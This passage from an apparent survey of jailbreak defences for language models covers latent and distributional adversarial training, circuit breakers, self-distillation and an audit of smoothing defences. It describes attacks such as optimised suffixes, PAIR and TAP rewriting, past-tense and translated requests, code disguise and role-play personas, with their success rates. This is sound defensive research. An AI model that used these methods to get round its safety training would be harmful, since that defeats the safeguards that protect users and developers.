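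Training on altered embeddings clearly helped against real GCG suffixes, but it protected less consistently against PAIR. CAT made no difference to PAIR's success on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral, whereas CAPO stopped nearly all PAIR attacks, even though both methods train on the same kind of perturbation. A PAIR prompt can surround a request with whole new sentences, so it is not a small change to the embeddings of the plain request. Any protection against PAIR therefore has to come from generalisation, which evidently depends on the loss as well as the perturbation set.

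On Zephyr, CAT also resisted PAIR better than R2D2 did. The paper's text gives PAIR's success rate as 10% against CAT and 40% against R2D2, but its chart shows 0% and 60%.

Further experiments support the idea that the attacks themselves matter. Gemma became no more robust when Xhonneux and colleagues trained it with CAPO's loss but without attacks. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG. However, for a correlation that high, their reported $p$-value of 0.0075 suggests they had only four data points.

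They also noticed that the models had partly learned to recognise a style of writing. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly direct commands. Both R2D2 and their own models tended to refuse requests in that style and accept politer versions, whether or not they were harmful. This is the simplest kind of failure on fluent language, since it involves no story, persona or search.

MixAT, a method from 2025, tries to widen the range of training attacks by rephrasing the harmful request and then perturbing the embeddings of the rephrased text.

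### Perturbing internal activations

A language model processes embeddings through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Latent adversarial training perturbs these activations instead of the embeddings, in the hope that one change can stand in for many different prompts that would have a similar effect inside the model.

Casper and colleagues proposed an early version in 2024. Xhonneux and colleagues describe its attack as making the correct output less likely, as in adversarial training of image models, rather than aiming for a particular harmful reply. In some cases, the training helped models forget hidden triggers that someone had planted in their training data.

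Sheshadri and colleagues then introduced a targeted version. If $h$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer, the attack looks for the direction $v$ that maximises

$$\log p_\theta\left(\hat{y} \mid x,\; h+\lambda\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the change. The model then learns to refuse despite this change.

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) computes its attack by subtraction instead of searching for one. It averages the model's activations for a set of harmless requests and subtracts the average for a set of harmful ones. Adding the difference to a harmful request's activations makes them resemble those of a harmless request. This can suppress the refusal because refusal in chat models depends heavily on a single direction in the activations. ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when their activations along that direction resemble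 those of harmless ones.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that both methods train on too narrow a range of failures. The targeted version keeps steering the model towards fixed harmful replies, and removing the refusal direction mostly makes the model comply directly. Real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and answers in other languages.

Their method, from October 2026, searches for 64 directions at once and needs no example of a harmful reply. It adds each direction $v_k$ to the activations at layer 10 and measures the average change $c_k$ at layer 20 over a batch of harmful requests. The search then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are these changes:

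$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}} \left\| \left[c_1,\dots,c_{64}\right] \right\|_*, \qquad \|v_k\| = 1.$$

The nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, is large when the columns are long and point in different directions. For two changes of length 1, it is $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The search therefore favours strong effects that differ from one another. It also favours changes that are consistent across the batch, because inconsistent ones shrink when averaged.

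This formula does not measure harm, so the search could in principle find directions that only produce nonsense. But in one trace of the search, the share of outputs a judge scored as harmful rose from 17% to about 70% within a few steps. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all 64 directions, while another term keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

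Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three models. The scores below are for Qwen2.5, on a scale where 100 is the most harmful. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once, and CodeChameleon disguises requests as programming tasks.

| Training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 |
| Targeted latent | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 |
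| Refusal-feature | 6.2 | 15.1 | 18.9 |
| Target-free latent | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 |

The new method did best in every column, but by uneven margins. It cut the CodeChameleon score to a third of the score under refusal-feature training, but TAP, which rewrites requests in natural language, remained the most effective of the seven attacks tested. The attacks all date from 2022 to 2024, so none was designed with this defence in mind.

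Diversity seems to explain much of the gain. In a separate experiment, the researchers found 512 directions and trained one model on all of them and another on the 64 that differed most. The two models were about equally robust, and both did better than a model trained on a single targeted direction.

The method also takes only 0.012 seconds per direction, compared with 0.85 seconds for targeted latent training and 0.24 seconds for ReFAT. It is faster because it processes all the directions in parallel, which uses roughly 64 times as much memory for activations during the search.

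Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding a vector to the activations explores only straight-line changes near the model's normal state, while the effects of real jailbreaks are probably more complicated. This limitation applies to all these latent methods.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 as an alternative to adversarial training. Their method also trains the model further, but it does not search for attacks. It alters the activations associated with harmful output, so that the model cannot easily continue a harmful reply even if a prompt has caused it to start one. In principle, this should work against any jailbreak, because it targets what the model is about to produce rather than the form of the request.

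The original evaluation included attacks that could change the input embeddings without a size limit, but these succeeded only 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought these rates were suspiciously low because unlimited attacks of this type should nearly always work. They improved the attack and raised its success rate to 100% on both models.

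Part of the increase came from checking 20 replies per request, which gives the attack more chances to succeed. Attacks on embeddings are mainly a concern for open models, because an attacker needs access to the model's internals. The result shows that the original test greatly overstated circuit breakers' robustness to this attack, but it does not measure how well they resist ordinary prompts.

### Model size and the balance of computing

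Adversarial training might work better on larger models, as it did for images. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They mostly used language models as classifiers, for tasks such as spotting spam, so that they could tell without a judge model whether an attack had worked. The models had between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters.

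In each round of training, researchers generated 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of attacks and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further training brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more computation in total, because each round required more.

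Howe and colleagues also calculated how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender uses more computation for training. For every model size, doubling the defender's computation increased the amount the attacker needed, but by less than a factor of two. For example, if the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, 100 times as much computation for training would mean that an attack needed only ten times as much.

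The balance of compute shifted towards the defender as models got larger. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. However, this is an extrapolation from classifiers under suffix attacks, and it covers only compute, which matters little to someone who writes a jailbreak by hand.

Howe and colleagues' most relevant result for fluent language is that robustness depended on where the attack appeared. They trained models on GCG strings at the end of the text, then tested them with strings in other places. When the string came 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust, though they ran this test only once per model because it took a lot of compute. These attacks were still short strings from the same search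 algorithm, whereas a semantic jailbreak differs far more from the training attacks.

### Fixed attacks and search during training

Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that train on attack examples, including circuit breakers, and found that attacks adapted to each one succeeded in nearly every case. Li, Han and colleagues found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that experienced testers, using several turns of ordinary conversation, usually obtained harmful replies from models with such defences that had resisted most automated attacks. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the human and automated success rates, because the human testers worked under different conditions.

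Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures they found to training on fixed or weak attacks. A model can learn to resist a fixed set of attacks without becoming robust in general, and an attacker who searches against the finished model can then find prompts outside that set. Image researchers had the same problem with precomputed attacks. They got meaningful robustness only when they repeated the search during training, so that each new attack targeted the model's current weaknesses. Even then, the protection applied to the kinds of attack that the search could produce.

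The three defences in this test did not include R2D2, CAT or latent adversarial training, which all search during training. For these methods, the evidence for the argument comes from other experiments. R2D2 protected better against GCG than against PAIR, and Howe and colleagues' classifiers resisted strings at the end of a text but not at the beginning. CAPO's results against PAIR are the main exception, since CAPO's search never produced a fluent prompt.

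Li and colleagues tested latent adversarial training. The best of six automated attacks succeeded on about 6% of requests, while human testers succeeded on about 75%. The training included a search for weaknesses, but only by changing the model's activations on harmful requests, not by holding conversations with it.

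## Distributional adversarial training: widening the training examples

Most of the methods in the last section start from a fixed list of harmful requests and search for attacks close to each one. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this list is too narrow. The researchers wanted to explain why models trained against optimised strings still failed when someone put a request in the past tense or translated it.

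### The past-tense and translation failures

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, trying up to 20 rewordings of each. Against R2D2, the model trained on GCG strings, this raised the success rate from 23% to 98%. The increase was smaller with a second judge model, from 21% to 56%.

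They also added the missing examples to the training data of another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. When past-tense requests paired with refusals made up 5% of the data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but wrong refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. At 2%, the attack still succeeded on 24% of requests, and wrong refusals rose only to 6%. A developer who knows about a gap like this can therefore repair it.

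*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that translating requests into languages that are rare in training data raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 from under 1% to 79%. That figure counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four languages, and the best single language reached 53%. The study tested GPT-4's ordinary safety training, whereas the past-tense result concerns a model trained against optimised strings.

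### Two sources of error

Let $\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)$ be the robust loss for a prompt $x$ and a harmful answer $y$. It is high if some allowed change to the prompt makes the model likely to give that answer. The population robust risk is the average of this loss over all the prompts and harmful answers that occur together in natural language, whose distribution Hu and colleagues write as $\tilde q$:

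$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\left[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\right].$$

Nobody can compute this average, so developers use a training set of $n$ examples. The average over those examples is the empirical robust risk:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

Even this is only an estimate in practice, because the search may miss the most damaging change. If $\hat R_{\text{emp}}$ is the average loss that the search actually finds, the total error is

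$$R_{\text{pop}}-\hat R_{\text{emp}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{too few kinds of example}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-\hat R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{search misses the worst change}}.$$

A better search reduces only the second term. A past-tense version of a request is a new example that may lie far outside the range the search explores around the original. Hu and colleagues argue that research on adversarial training has concentrated on the search and neglected the first term.

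They also distinguish model-specific prompts from data-specific ones. A model-specific prompt, such as a GCG string, exploits the quirks of one model and often fails on others. A data-specific prompt would plausibly come before a harmful answer in ordinary text. Such a prompt is likely to work on many models because developers train them on much the same text.

### Generating prompts from answers

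To get more data-specific prompts, Hu and colleagues need to work backwards from a harmful answer to prompts that might have led to it. An ordinary language model is poorly suited to this because it generates text from left to right, predicting an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so it can also generate a prompt to fit a given answer.

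Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), starts with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each paired with an answer that complies. For each answer, the diffusion model LLaDA generates 1,000 prompts. The researchers run these on the model they want to protect and keep the 16 per answer that a judge model scores as most successful, which gives 1,600 training prompts.

They then apply continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method that perturbs embeddings, to these prompts. Leaving out the weights on the individual terms, the objective is

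$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\left(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\right)\right]+\lambda\,L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts, $\delta$ is the change to the embeddings and $r$ is a refusal. The term $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour in ordinary conversations. Hu and colleagues put no practical limit on the size of $\delta$. They limited the search to 20 steps for Llama 3 and 40 for Qwen2.5.

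### Robustness on two models

The main test used five attacks on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. A request counted as broken if any attempt by any attack produced an answer that the judge scored as harmful. This standard is demanding because three of the attacks made about 1,000 attempts per request.

The table shows results on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The random-typo attack misspells and scrambles the request in 1,000 ways, and the generated-prompt attack tries 1,024 prompts written by a diffusion model. The table omits the fifth attack, which repeats the plain request 1,000 times and succeeded on at most 4% of requests against the defences shown.

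| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random typos | Generated prompts | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts, no inner search | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers did worse than MixAT, with attacks succeeding on 94% of requests in both cases. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests under DAT, 75% under MixAT and 93% under CAT. Models trained with DAT refused many harmless requests, as did the other adversarially trained models.

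CAT stopped every random-typo attack but very few generated prompts, while training on generated prompts without the inner search did the reverse. This is good evidence that the two sources of error are distinct. DAT combines the two methods and keeps most of the benefits of both, although the inner search seems to reduce robustness against generated prompts slightly (32% against 23%).

DAT's lead over MixAT comes entirely from the generated-prompt attack. On Llama 3, the other four attacks' separate success rates under MixAT add up to 10%, so together they succeeded on at most 10% of requests. Under DAT, they succeeded on at least 8%. On Qwen2.5, the two methods were also about equal against those four attacks.

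The generated-prompt attack is a favourable test for DAT because it uses the same generation method as DAT's training data. The test requests were new, though, so DAT did not simply memorise the attacks. The attack's results against earlier defences are still informative, as it succeeded on at least 75% of requests under every earlier defence in the comparison.

### More prompts, or better ones

Hu and colleagues varied the number of generated prompts per harmful request. With one prompt, the generated-prompt attack succeeded on 54% of requests, and with 16 it succeeded on 22%. (The main DAT model also trained on 16 prompts per request but scored 32%, so the settings were probably different.)

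The choice of prompts mattered at least as much as the number. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least successful of every 1,000 prompts, the attack still worked on 61% of requests, so training on one effective prompt helped more than training on 16 weak ones. They conclude that training has to cover prompts likely to produce harmful answers. The result also suggests that adding varied text to the training set does little unless it resembles what an attacker would use.

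### What the theorem bounds

Hu and colleagues prove that DAT's objective approximates the population robust risk if the diffusion model is accurate enough. They measure accuracy by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average robust loss when the prompts come from the diffusion model instead of natural language. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and

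$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\mathrm{TV}\left(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\right)\right]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $q(\cdot\mid y)$ is the natural distribution of prompts for the harmful answer $y$. Then

$$\left|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\right|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

For any single answer $y$, replacing one distribution with the other changes the average of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between them. Averaging this bound over the answers proves the result.

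With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the two risks can differ by 0.10. Suppose that 5% of natural prompts for harmful answers are of a kind that the diffusion model never writes, and that it otherwise matches natural language. Suppose also that training works perfectly on everything the diffusion model does write, so the loss there is $-1$, but fails completely on the missing kind, where the loss is $+1$. Then $R_{\text{diff}}$ is $-1$, and the population risk is

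$$0.95\times(-1)+0.05\times 1=-0.90.$$

The difference is exactly the 0.10 that the theorem allows. The average still looks excellent, but the theorem only limits how much an uncovered region can affect that average. An attacker can choose every prompt from that region and succeed every time.

Even a perfect diffusion model would not remove this problem. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the two averages are equal, but a kind of prompt that makes up one in a million natural examples would still contribute almost nothing to either. Rare failures also matter more when an attacker can make many attempts.

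It is also unclear whether $\varepsilon$ is small. Hu and colleagues do not estimate it, and small errors at each token can add up to a large distance between distributions of whole prompts. If $\varepsilon$ is close to 1, the bound is close to $2M$, and any two averages in that range differ by at most $2M$ anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) give a specific reason to doubt that $\varepsilon$ is small in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of adversarial uses of diffusion models. Developers usually filter harmful material out of training data, so a diffusion model may be unreliable about which prompts lead to harmful answers.

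The theorem also assumes an average over all the diffusion model's prompts and over the natural distribution of harmful answers, whereas in the experiments DAT trains on the 16 most successful prompts for each of 100 chosen answers. Hu and colleagues present the improvement from one prompt to 16 as evidence for the theorem. The improvement supports the general argument for wider coverage, but it does not test the bound, because $\varepsilon$ depends on the diffusion model, which was the same throughout.

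### Prompts from other sources

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, retested the DAT models that Hu and colleagues released. They used the same test requests and the same five attacks, but their version of PAIR was much stronger:

| Model | PAIR, original test | PAIR, retest | At least one attack, original test | At least one attack, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
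| Llama 3, undefended | 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3, DAT | 8% | 38% | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, undefended | 45% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, DAT | 0% | 35% | 18% | 44% |

DAT still halved PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 and cut it by more on Qwen2.5. On Llama 3, it was far more robust than latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, for which at least one attack succeeded on 96% and 98% of requests respectively. But PAIR replaced the generated prompts as the most successful attack on both DAT models. PAIR's prompts are fluent and come from a different source than DAT's training data, so they better test whether the wider training set covers natural language in general.

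None of these tests included past-tense requests. Chen and colleagues tested translation when they compared DAT with their target-free latent training. The scores below are on their 100-point harm scale, and the code column gives results for the CodeChameleon attack.

| Model and training | Translated requests | Requests disguised as code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, none added | 15.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5, targeted latent | 6.4 | 19.9 |
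| Qwen2.5, DAT | 6.0 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3, none added | 10.0 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3, targeted latent | 4.2 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3, DAT | 4.1 | 19.0 |
| Mistral, none added | 34.5 | 25.9 |
| Mistral, targeted latent | 11.3 | 22.8 |
| Mistral, DAT | 9.9 | 21.4 |

DAT substantially reduced harm from translated requests, but targeted latent training did almost as well without any generated prompts. So, at least in this test, resistance to translation did not depend on widening the training set. DAT had a clearer advantage against TAP, the attack that rewrites requests in natural language. Its scores on TAP were the lowest of the four existing defences on all three models.

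DAT barely helped against requests disguised as code. Chen and colleagues criticise DAT on the same grounds as targeted latent training, because it varies the prompts but keeps a fixed harmful answer for each request. The theorem would not reveal a gap in the kinds of answer, because it uses the same distribution of answers on both sides.

### Learning to stop partway through a reply

Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 replies to each of the 100 plain harmful requests, and more than 99.6% of the replies from each DAT model were the same short refusal. On Qwen2.5, training had made that sentence more probable and other refusals much less probable.

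In a test of how far the refusal extended beyond the opening words, the model had to continue a reply that began with a few tokens from a compliant answer. After eight such tokens, the DAT version of Qwen2.5 almost never refused directly. It usually stopped or repeated itself, and in a small share of cases it complied. Broken output is safer than a harmful answer, but it suggests that the model had learned how to begin a refusal and little about what to do once a reply had gone wrong.

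Their alternative, adversarial self-distillation, trains the model on its own jailbroken replies. At each position in such a reply, a frozen copy of the model sees the original request without the attack, followed by the same partial reply. Training moves the attacked model's probabilities for the next token towards the copy's by reducing

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})\,\middle\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right),$$

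where $\tilde x$ is the attacked prompt, $x$ is the original request, $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far and $p_0$ gives the copy's probabilities. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If its expected sum over the rest of the reply is $K$, the two models' chances of eventually refusing differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This helps only if the copy itself would refuse from that point, so for Llama 3 they also told the copy that the request was harmful.

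Self-distillation reduced the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded to 8% on Llama 3 and 14% on Qwen2.5. Applying it to the DAT version of Qwen2.5 reduced the share to 1%. Self-distillation improved recovery less consistently. After eight compliant tokens, the self-distilled Qwen2.5 refused more often than the DAT version, but the self-distilled Llama 3 refused less often than its DAT version (6% against 16%), and both Llama 3 versions complied 9% of the time.

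The low attack success rates come from a favourable test. Akhondzadeh and colleagues included GCG, PAIR, random typos and generated prompts in the training attacks, and used them all again in the evaluation on different requests. The 1% therefore measures resistance to familiar kinds of attack. An attacker could still use a kind of prompt that neither the diffusion model nor the other training attacks produce.

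## The 2026 audit of six defences on fluent jailbreaks

Most tests of smoothing defences use GCG, PAIR or AutoDAN, which all generate prompts automatically. Pratap and colleagues instead tested defences on 100 prompts in ordinary language, mostly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. The prompts use role-play, personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings, and average about 400 tokens, compared with 16 for an AdvBench request.

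The researchers ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation. People who run a model this way don't get the moderation that companies add to their online services, so they may rely on a wrapper, software that checks or alters prompts before the model answers. Five of the six wrappers in the study handle single prompts: SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, self-denoised smoothing, semantic smoothing and a perplexity filter. The sixth monitors a whole conversation and can stop it.

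The study has 13,800 records, but 6,000 of them come from the conversation test, and many others are the same prompts scored at several settings. Most comparisons between a defended and an undefended model use 100 prompts.

### Predicting how each defence would fail

For each defence, Pratap and colleagues wrote down what an attack has to be like for the defence to work. They then asked whether a fluent jailbreak fits that description and, if not, what the results should look like. They fixed these predictions before inspecting the data:

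| Defence | What the defence assumes about the attack | Predicted result on fluent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | It sits in a suffix that a few typos break | Success at or above the undefended rate, however many copies vote |
| Erase-and-check | It sits in a block at the end of the prompt | The same success rate however much text the defence deletes |
| Self-denoised smoothing | It disappears when the model fills in masked words | Success close to the undefended rate, with extra noise from the vote |
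| Semantic smoothing | It disappears when the wording changes but the meaning stays | Success at or above the undefended rate |
| Perplexity filter | It is less probable than ordinary text | Almost no detections at any threshold |

This makes the study more informative than a list of success rates, because a result could have contradicted the explanation. But some predictions were easy to satisfy. Attack success can't fall below zero, so a prediction of "at or above the undefended rate" is bound to hold when the undefended model already resists every prompt.

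### Averages and individual models

Four of the six models (Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6) did resist every single-turn prompt without any defence. Nearly all the successful attacks were on Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1:

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of the other four | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 1.0% | 15.17% |
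| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 4.0% | 13.16% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% | 10.66% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 0.4% | 16.00% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 1.6% | 11.53% |

No defence moved the overall average attack success rate by more than 2.67 percentage points in either direction. But the average could not have fallen far, because only two of the six models, Phi-4 and Granite, had any room for improvement. Halving attack success on both would have lowered the average by less than seven points.

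Pratap and colleagues stress that attack success rose in 11 of the 30 pairings of a model with a single-turn defence. Seven of those 11 involve the four models whose attack success rate was zero without a defence, so it could only stay the same or rise. In the ten pairings with Phi-4 or Granite, success fell in six and rose in four. The defences were unreliable on these two models, but the count of 11 makes them look worse than they were.

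### Why the prompts kept working

The audit ran SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt and swapped 10% of the characters in each copy, or roughly 160 characters for a prompt of average length. A person can still follow a story with that many typos, and evidently so can a language model. The vote across the copies should therefore mostly match the undefended model's behaviour. Most of the SmoothLLM results fit this, including Granite's fall from 56% to 49%, which could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.32$).

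Pratap and colleagues tested erase-and-check by deleting up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt from the end (about 40, 118 and 198 tokens). Average attack success was 13.16% at all three limits. For any one prompt, the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe.

The certificate does not apply here, because no deletion turns a role-play prompt into a plain harmful request. The framing usually starts in the first few sentences and continues throughout, so the first half of the prompt is still a role-play prompt. A filter that detects the harmful framing can flag the whole prompt without deleting anything, and deletion is unlikely to help a filter that misses it.

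Erase-and-check is supposed to reject a prompt if the filter flags even one version of it. In 283 of the audit's records, the filter flagged every version, yet 91 of these records were successful jailbreaks. The audit's implementation may therefore have differed from the published method, which makes the 13.16% weaker evidence about erase-and-check than the argument about where the attack sits.

Self-denoised smoothing hid 30% of each prompt, had the model fill the gaps, and took a vote across seven copies. This can remove a GCG suffix, because a meaningless string has no fluent original to restore. With a persona prompt, the model can largely infer the missing text from the remaining 70%, so the most natural completion restores the persona prompt.

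Semantic smoothing has a similar problem. It rewords the prompt but is meant to preserve what the user asked for, so that harmless requests still get useful answers. In a fluent jailbreak, the story and the harmful request are both part of what the user asked for, so a faithful rewording keeps both. Pratap and colleagues suggest that rewording may occasionally help the attacker by putting the request in a form the model has not learned to refuse. Their data do not establish this, because the rises on Phi-4 and Granite are small enough to be due to chance ($p$ is about 0.15 and 0.28 by the test they use elsewhere).

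Summaries, which gave most of the benefit in the original tests, do not always remove the fictional setting. In Ji and colleagues' example, the summary of a PAIR prompt still casts the model as a character in a story. The audit used seven meaning-preserving copies of each prompt. If that means one copy for each of the seven operations, the other six could outvote the summary, which would put the defence at a greater disadvantage than in its original design.

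The perplexity detector gave the clearest result. It flagged nothing in 3,000 checks because the prompts were at least as probable as ordinary text. The method's inventors had already warned that it does not work on prompts written by people.

### The rise on Phi-4 and the fall on Granite

With SmoothLLM, attack success on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% ($p \approx 0.03$). Pratap and colleagues call this the largest single-turn effect in their study, but the effect of self-denoised smoothing on Granite was twice as large, with attack success falling from 56% to 28%.

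The audit did not correct for making 30 comparisons. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance. The usual correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Even for only the ten comparisons on Phi-4 and Granite, $p$ would have to be below 0.005. The fall on Granite easily meets this threshold ($p < 0.0001$), but the rise on Phi-4 fails to meet it.

Their test also treats the defended and undefended results as independent samples, although both came from the same 100 prompts. Counting how many prompts changed in each direction would be more informative. The rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 would be strong evidence of harm if 14 prompts started working and none stopped, but weak evidence if 38 started working and 24 stopped.

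Typos may make Phi-4 less safe because they leave the story intact but disturb the wording that the model has learned to refuse. A model with firm refusals would still refuse, but one close to the boundary would start to comply. Pratap and colleagues therefore predict that more typos would make Phi-4 even less safe, but they have not tested this.

Voting could also explain part of the rise. If a prompt works on Phi-4 three times in four, it succeeds in a vote of ten copies 92% of the time. But even if every successful prompt worked this often, voting alone would raise the average only from 24% to about 30%.

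Some independent evidence suggests that the same defence can help one model and harm another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a SmoothLLM-style vote over four copies of each prompt, again with 10% of characters swapped. The prompts came from a search that combines fluent framing sentences, and identical prompts were run with and without the vote. On Vicuna, the vote cut attack success from 76% to 54%. On Llama 2, which refuses much more readily, one set of prompts succeeded 42% of the time without the vote and 53% with it.

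In the Llama 2 test, 23 prompts worked only with the vote and 12 only without it, which could still be chance ($p = 0.09$). A second set of prompts showed almost no change, from 15% to 17%. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that, much as with Phi-4, typos break the model's refusals instead of the attack. The two studies make it plausible that SmoothLLM sometimes backfires, but neither proves it. The Vicuna result shows that the vote can also help against fluent prompts.

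The fall on Granite deserves more weight than the audit gives it. Pratap and colleagues attribute the results of self-denoised smoothing to noise from the vote, but a change this large is unlikely to be noise. They also suggest that masking sometimes removes enough of the role-play to make Granite refuse, which is a real benefit. This explanation fits the results of Ji and colleagues, whose defence made Vicuna refuse more PAIR prompts.

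The reported rates leave out 43 of the 600 runs with self-denoised smoothing, which ended in errors. If the errors were spread evenly across models, about seven Granite results are missing. Counting all seven as jailbreaks would raise Granite's attack success rate under the defence to only about 33%, still a large fall from the undefended rate. On Phi-4, by contrast, attack success rose from 24% to 36% with the defence ($p \approx 0.064$).

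*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) reports a similar split for a defence that rewords each prompt once, without voting. Attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral. This is weak evidence because the study used 20 prompts per model, half of them encoded or otherwise obscured. Its keyword judge also counted some of Llama 3.1's refusals as jailbreaks, which may have inflated the 45%.

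### How far to trust the comparisons

Some of the audit's results cannot be effects of the defences as published. Erase-and-check and the perplexity filter only block prompts, so they should never make an attack succeed more often. Yet attack success rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with erase-and-check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. If the true rate on DeepSeek-R1 had been the same in both runs, a gap that large would occur less than one time in a thousand. Something else must have changed between the runs, such as the judge's labels or the way the software handled prompts. The same change could have affected the Phi-4 result.

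Randomness in the models' outputs adds to the problem. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four models, each with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). The judge's verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full answer for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Many of these changes cancel out in an average over 100 prompts, but a difference of a few points between single runs is still weak evidence of a real difference.

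The judge was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. Three people checked a subset of its labels, but Pratap and colleagues do not report how often these checkers agreed with it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* puts the original Llama Guard's agreement with experts at around 80%. Replies to role-play can be especially hard to judge, because a model may play along without giving any useful information. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested other judges on 330 replies that were not refusals. About 35% of the replies that one widely used judge labelled as jailbreaks were not jailbreaks according to human labels.

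The prompts may make some models look safer than they are. The one prompt that Pratap and colleagues print in full sets up a role-play and ends with a request for only a short acknowledgement. A model could accept the role completely and still write nothing harmful in that first reply. If many of the 100 prompts work this way, the single-turn rates understate how well the framing works.

The audit also has no results for GCG suffixes. Such results would have shown whether its versions of the defences work on the attacks they were designed to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed included this check, and their vote blocked every prompt that used a fixed suffix.

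The audit did not adapt any of its prompts to a defence. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their search against the vote on Llama 2, it found prompts that worked 42% of the time even on the undefended model, compared with 15% for prompts found by searching against the undefended model itself. Testing with ready-made prompts can therefore make both the model and its defence look safer than they are.

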